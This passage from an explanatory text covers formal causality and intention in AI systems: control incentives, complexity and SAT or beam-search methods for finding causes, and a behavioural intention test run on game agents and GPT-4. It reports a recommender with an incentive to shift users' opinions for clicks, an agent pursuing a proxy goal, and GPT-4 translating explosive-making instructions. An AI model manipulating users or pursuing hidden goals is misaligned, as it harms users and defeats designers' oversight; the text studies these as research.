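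Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to utility. The same condition applies to intention, so the graph alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

An *impact incentive* is broader and includes side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if its optimal action influences that variable, even if the agent gains nothing from the influence. Bob has an impact incentive on the smoke, since he cannot burn the garage without producing it. An impact incentive requires a path from the decision to the variable, but does not require one from the variable to utility.

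The difference matters for the system that recommends posts and might change users' opinions to get more clicks. Let D = 1 if the system shows provocative posts, and let O = 1 if the user's opinions shift, which happens exactly when the posts are provocative (O = D). The number of clicks is 3 + 2·O − D, so provocative posts get 4 clicks and neutral ones get 3. Without the shift in opinions, provocative posts would get only 2, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

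Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions instead of actual clicks. The system's utility is then 3 − D, and neutral posts are best. No path now leads from the changed opinions to utility, so the designer can rule out an instrumental control incentive on those opinions without knowing the numbers.

The designer cannot conclude that opinions will stay the same. If provocative posts attract clicks even from users whose opinions have not changed, the predicted number might be 3 + D. The system would then show provocative posts and shift opinions as a side effect, so it would still have an impact incentive. To rule out this incentive from the graph, the designer would have to remove every path from the posts to opinions, which is hardly possible when people read the posts every day.

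The conclusion about instrumental control also depends on the graph being right. If engineers later retrain the click predictor on the behaviour of users whose opinions have shifted, those opinions affect future predictions, so a model that includes the later rounds again has a path from opinions to utility. The incentive is defined for optimal policies and a stated utility. A trained system that has learned to pursue something else may have a reason to change opinions that is missing from the designer's graph.

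## How are minimal sets found?

The models so far have been small enough to check by hand, but models of real events can be much larger. Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *From Checking to Inference*, mention a 95-factor model of a mid-air collision over Germany in 2002. Those factors have about 4·10²⁸ subsets, far too many to try one by one. How much of this work one can avoid depends on the definition and the shape of the graph. If nobody knows the equations, one has to experiment instead.

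### Why is minimality costly to check?

To prove that Suzy's throw passes AC2 in the 2015 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, it is enough to name a witness set. The variable for Billy's rock hitting is one, and anyone can confirm this by solving the equations once. It is just as easy to prove that a cause is not minimal, by naming a smaller set that passes. But no single example can prove that a set is minimal, because every smaller set must fail with every witness set.

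Computer scientists sort such questions into classes:

- A question is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, even if the proof is hard to find.
- It is in *co-NP* if every "no" answer has such a proof.
- It is in *D₁* if it combines an NP question with a co-NP question. An example is whether the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly ten members. Any ten mutual friends prove that it has at least ten, but ruling out eleven is a co-NP question.
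- It is in *Σ₂* if it has the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", like a chess player's search for a move that no answer can defeat.
- It is in *D₂* if it combines a Σ₂ question with the negation of another.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. With known methods, solving a complete problem in any of these classes can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

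*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) gives the complexity results for the two older versions of the definition. Ibrahim and Pretschner report Halpern's results for the 2015 version.

| Version | Is this set of events a cause? | Is this single event a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Σ₂-complete, or NP-complete if all variables are binary | the same, since every cause is a single event |
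| 2005 | D₂-complete | Σ₂-complete, even if all variables are binary |
| 2015 | D₁-complete | NP-complete |

Most of the differences come from part (b) of AC2. The older versions require a witness set for which the outcome still occurs no matter which of the remaining variables return to their actual values. The 2015 version has no part (b), so only the search for a witness set remains, which is an NP problem. The minimality clause adds the second half of D₁ or D₂.

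The 2005 revision stopped the gun that B never fired from counting as a cause, but it also made causes harder to check, until the 2015 revision made checking easier. The difficulty with sets of several events may seldom matter under the 2005 version, since Aleksandrowicz and colleagues note that the causes in all the standard examples are single events.

Explanations are even harder to find. Using the 2001 version, Eiter and Lukasiewicz place the problem in *Σ₃*, which allows one more round of choice and reply. To find an explanation, we choose a set for which every smaller set fails. A smaller set fails only if every possible witness set has a counterexample.

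In the 2015 version, checking minimality takes few tests, but each test can take a lot of computation. If a set of events passes AC2, it still passes when we add another variable, because we can set that variable to the value it has in the successful test, and the outcome still does not occur. (The definition allows this even if that value is the actual one.) The condition is therefore monotone, so we can check minimality by removing one member at a time. For a cause with 20 events, this takes 20 tests instead of a million. With 30 other variables, though, each test may require searching about a billion possible witness sets.

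For intention, by contrast, testing one set of variables is quick, because we only solve the equations for each alternative action in each setting the agent thinks possible. But the condition is not monotone, so we may have to test every subset. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the problem is Σ₂-complete, because it requires deciding whether some set passes while all its proper subsets fail. The degree of blameworthiness they define involves no minimal set and is easy to compute.

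They expect intention to be manageable to compute in practice, because usually only a few outcomes matter to an agent's utility. If the minimal set has at most k members, the computation time grows only as a polynomial of degree k in the number of variables and actions. A model with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ subsets, but only 166,750 non-empty ones with three members or fewer. Ward and colleagues' definition requires a larger search, because it also involves choosing a subset of each variable's settings. With ten variables that each have ten settings, there are again about 10³⁰ possibilities.

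### Using the graph to shrink the problem

A member of a candidate cause is unnecessary if it has no path to the outcome or if all its paths there run through other members. Eiter and Lukasiewicz show that finding the remaining members takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

They also remove variables from the model, extending a method by Mark Hopkins. They keep the candidate, the outcome, every variable on a path between them, and the direct causes of the variables on those paths. To test Billy's throw, for instance, we need the variables for his rock hitting and the bottle shattering, and the one for Suzy's rock hitting, because it directly affects both. We can drop Suzy's throw and treat her hit as given.

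After this pruning, some graphs are simple enough for a fast exact method. In a tree that leads to the outcome, only one path connects each candidate event to the outcome, so we can work backwards from there. At each variable, we record which values would prevent the outcome and which would preserve it, for each setting of the other direct causes. This takes polynomial time if there is a limit on how many values and direct causes each variable has.

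The method also works for *layered* graphs, in which every arrow leads from one layer to the next, as long as the layers are narrow. For example, the lock fails if its motor stops or its control signal is lost, and a power failure contributes to both. Its graph is not a tree, because two paths lead from the power failure to the lock, but it has three layers: the basic faults, then the motor and the signal, then the lock. The bottle model is not layered, because Suzy's hit affects the bottle both directly and through Billy's hit. Eiter and Lukasiewicz prove that explanations are also quick to check on narrow layered graphs and on such trees.

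### Handing the search to a solver

Many real graphs are neither trees nor layered. For these, one can use a *SAT solver*, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true or establishes that there are none. To test Suzy's throw, we give the solver a formula with these requirements:

- Suzy does not throw.
- The bottle does not shatter.
- Every other variable either follows its equation or keeps its actual value.

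The solver finds a solution in which neither rock hits. The variable for Suzy's hit follows its equation. Billy's rock would also hit under its equation, since he throws and nothing stops it, so the variable for his hit is held at its actual value and forms the witness set. The solver finds this set without trying every possible one. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) reports checking causes this way in models of more than 4,000 binary variables in under five seconds.

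They first checked minimality by letting each member of the candidate either change or stay as it was, and then examining every solution for members that had not needed to change. This was less efficient because some formulas have an enormous number of solutions.

In 2020, Ibrahim and Pretschner turned the check into an optimisation problem. The solver looks for the solution that changes the fewest members of the candidate, but at least one. Given the candidate "Suzy threw and Billy threw", it changes only Suzy's throw. This shows that the pair is not minimal and identifies the cause within it. The method works because a smallest set is always subset-minimal.

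These checks took seconds in models with more than 8,000 variables. Ibrahim and Pretschner compared two kinds of solver, one for linear constraints on whole numbers and one that satisfies as many parts of a logical formula as possible. The second was faster in many cases. They also developed a method that finds a cause without being given a candidate, and this method took minutes. All of these methods require binary variables and a complete set of equations.

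### Searching for all the causes

An investigator may want every cause of an accident, not just one. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents an approximate search for the full set of causes under the 2015 version. The search handles variables with more than two values, and it can run without the equations as long as there is some way, such as a simulator, to find out whether the outcome would occur under a given intervention.

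The basic method is a *beam search*. It begins with interventions on single variables and keeps the most promising ones, up to a limit called the beam size. It then extends each by one more variable, which it either changes or holds at its actual value, and repeats. In the bottle example, no single intervention saves the bottle. Among the pairs, stopping Suzy's throw while holding Billy's rock at a miss saves it, so her throw is a cause. Stopping both throws also works, but the search discards that pair because it contains a smaller cause.

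Requiring minimality creates work but also saves some, because the search can skip every set that contains a known cause. When Reyd and colleagues turned off this pruning in tests on small random models, the median number of interventions to evaluate rose from 1,342 to 13,464.

A second method uses the graph. It finds the ways to prevent the outcome by changing its direct causes, then replaces those variables with their own direct causes, and continues upstream. Following only the minimal sets can miss causes. Suppose a machine stops if either of its two dials reads 2 or if both read 1. Both read 0, so the machine runs. Each dial is a cause by itself, because setting it to 2 would stop the machine. But each dial is controlled by its own switch, which can raise it only to 1. The machine stops only if both switches change, so the pair of switches is a cause. The method finds this pair by working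 back from both dials together, which are not a minimal set. Reyd and colleagues prove that the exact version of their method, which also follows such non-minimal sets, finds all the causes.

They tested both methods on Ibrahim and Pretschner's models of attackers trying to steal a computer's master key. By the published equations, a model with ten attackers has 113 variables. The graph-based method found every cause in about 0.02 seconds for two attackers, 0.15 for five and 1.2 for ten. The basic beam search did poorly with five or more attackers. When it only had to find a smallest cause, the graph-based method always succeeded, and with small and medium beams it was also faster than their own version of Ibrahim and Pretschner's method.

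Reyd and colleagues also generated 300 random models with up to ten variables, small enough to find the correct causes by trying everything.

| Method | Models with exactly the right causes | Median number of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based, exact | 100% | 938 |
| Beam search with no limits | 100% | 1,342 |
| Beam search, beam size 256 | 83% | 1,331 |
| Beam search, beam size 4 | 59% | 148 |
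| Graph-based, one false arrow added per variable | 100% | 1,256 |
| Graph-based, up to one arrow missing per variable | 40% | 256 |

As with the path theorem, extra arrows in the graph do little harm, but missing arrows lead to wrong answers. When every cause was a single event, the unlimited beam search needed fewer evaluations than the graph-based method because it finds such causes early.

If the model is random, the same intervention may prevent the outcome on one run and not on the next. Reyd and colleagues then count the outcome as prevented if its frequency is below a threshold, and they use most of the runs on doubtful cases. The right threshold depends on how noisy the system is, and the method provides no way to find it. When each variable had a 10% chance of taking a wrong value, a threshold of 0.30 gave exactly the right causes in about 70% of the random models, compared with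 fewer than 40% for a threshold of 0.15.

A beam search also needs a rule for judging which interventions are promising. For the attackers, Reyd and colleagues preferred interventions that left fewer variables at 1. In earlier work on a simulated flock that collides with an obstacle, they used the distance from the obstacle's centre. They have no general method for finding such rules. They also know of no real system with both a structural-equation model and known actual causes, so it is hard to say how well these results would carry over to a real accident.

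### Working without the equations

In a complex environment, a simulator may not be available either. Chuck and colleagues divide the possible states into regions according to which variables matter in each, and train an algorithm to learn these regions from observations. The algorithm learns to predict the outcome from as few variables as possible in each state. In simulated robot pushing and a small version of the video game Breakout, it identified actual causes more accurately than methods that rely on rules of thumb, such as whether two objects are close together.

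To find out what an agent intends, we would also need to know its beliefs and utilities, which are hard to determine for a real AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses only behaviour, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent still acts as before. For example, Bob would leave the garage alone if he learned that his aunt would give him the insurance sum anyway, but not if he learned that someone else would wreck Alice's car.

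To make this precise, they describe an agent by a *policy oracle*, a function that gives the policy the agent would adopt under each possible intervention. The agent *behaviourally intends* an outcome if the outcome belongs to a minimal set of variables that, if guaranteed, would change the agent's policy. As in their belief-based definition, we may guarantee each variable in only some settings, and those sets of settings must also be minimal.

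The test covers someone who smokes against their better judgement, because it requires only that they would stop if they could get the pleasure without cigarettes.

### When do behaviour and beliefs give the same answer?

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses a policy with the highest expected utility under every intervention and departs from its baseline policy only for a strictly higher utility.

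The proof uses the fact that guaranteeing outcomes the agent's chosen policy would have produced anyway does not change that policy's value. An agent that always chooses the best policy will therefore switch only if the guarantee has made some alternative at least as good, which is the condition in the belief-based definition. Conversely, if an alternative has become better, such an agent must switch to it.

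The second condition matters when two actions are equally good. In Ward and colleagues' version of the garage story, Bob loses nothing by burning the garage, so once the payment is guaranteed, burning it is as good as not burning it. If he burned it anyway, he would fail the behavioural test, although under the belief-based definition he intends to get the money.

The proof also requires the reference set to include every policy the agent might switch to. Daniel, the philanthropist, would switch to the other programme if someone guaranteed the 5 schools, so by the behavioural test he intends to help only schools. An observer watching his behaviour cannot follow Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's recommendation to restrict his alternatives to doing nothing.

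Many systems that are far from being optimal agents also pass the test. A thermostat turns the heating off if the room is going to be warm anyway, so by this definition it behaviourally intends the warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better a system fits the description of a rational agent.

### A game-playing agent and GPT-4

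In their 2024 paper, Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. In the standard version, the agent starts at the left end of the level and the coin is always at the right end. Earlier researchers had found that an agent trained this way learns to run to the end and ignores coins placed elsewhere. With the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

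The positive verdict is easier to justify than the negative one. If guaranteeing a single outcome changes the behaviour, that outcome is a minimal set by itself, because the only smaller set is the empty set, and guaranteeing no outcomes leaves the behaviour unchanged. If the behaviour stays the same, the outcome may still belong to a larger minimal set. For example, Louis intends to kill both of his victims, but he would still plant his bomb if only one of them were going to die anyway. Ruling out this possibility for the coin would require testing it together with other outcomes. Ward and colleagues say that checking every such set is infeasible, and that their result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

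We could narrow the possibilities further by starting the agent at the end of the level. If it then stopped running, being at the end would be enough on its own to make it stop, so no minimal set could contain both the end and the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4. They gave it a prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and compared the responses:

- A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, unless they were allergic. By the test, it had intended the user to get medical help.
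- With instructions to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but not if the user had suggested an apple.
- When its instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first hinted at monkeys. Once the user had said the word, it moved on to bananas. By the test, it intended this intermediate step too.

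### A lost reason or a changed prompt?

In a fourth example, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text with instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and GPT-4 did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues consider two interpretations and do not decide between them. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, just as Louis did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. If so, it taught the user unintentionally. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text from the start, and the new sentence may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. If so, it may have intended to teach the user.

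On either interpretation, GPT-4 refused because the new sentence changed its beliefs or its goal, not because the user's knowledge was guaranteed. The belief-based definition holds beliefs and goals fixed and changes only the equations for the guaranteed variables. A sentence in a prompt cannot isolate that change as cleanly, because it also gives the model new information.

A control prompt could help separate the two effects. The banana example already has one. Both versions add a suggestion about fruit, but only the banana achieves the goal, so mentioning a fruit does not by itself explain why GPT-4 stopped hinting. For the translation, one could add a sentence that names C-4 without implying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the mention of C-4 would be enough to explain the refusal. The heart attack example needs a control too, since news of an ambulance also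 implies that someone has taken the symptoms seriously.

It can also be hard to tell whether behaviour has changed. Ward and colleagues count any difference in meaning as a change of policy, and acknowledge that responses can depend on subtle features of the prompt. They show one response to each prompt, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently another time. It would be safer to collect many responses and compare how often each kind occurs, as Reyd and colleagues do for random models.

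Such a test would be practical with a short list of outcomes. Ten outcomes give 55 sets with one or two members. Twenty responses for each set and twenty for a matching control would total 2,200 responses. But someone would have to draw up the list, and the test could not reveal a reason missing from it.
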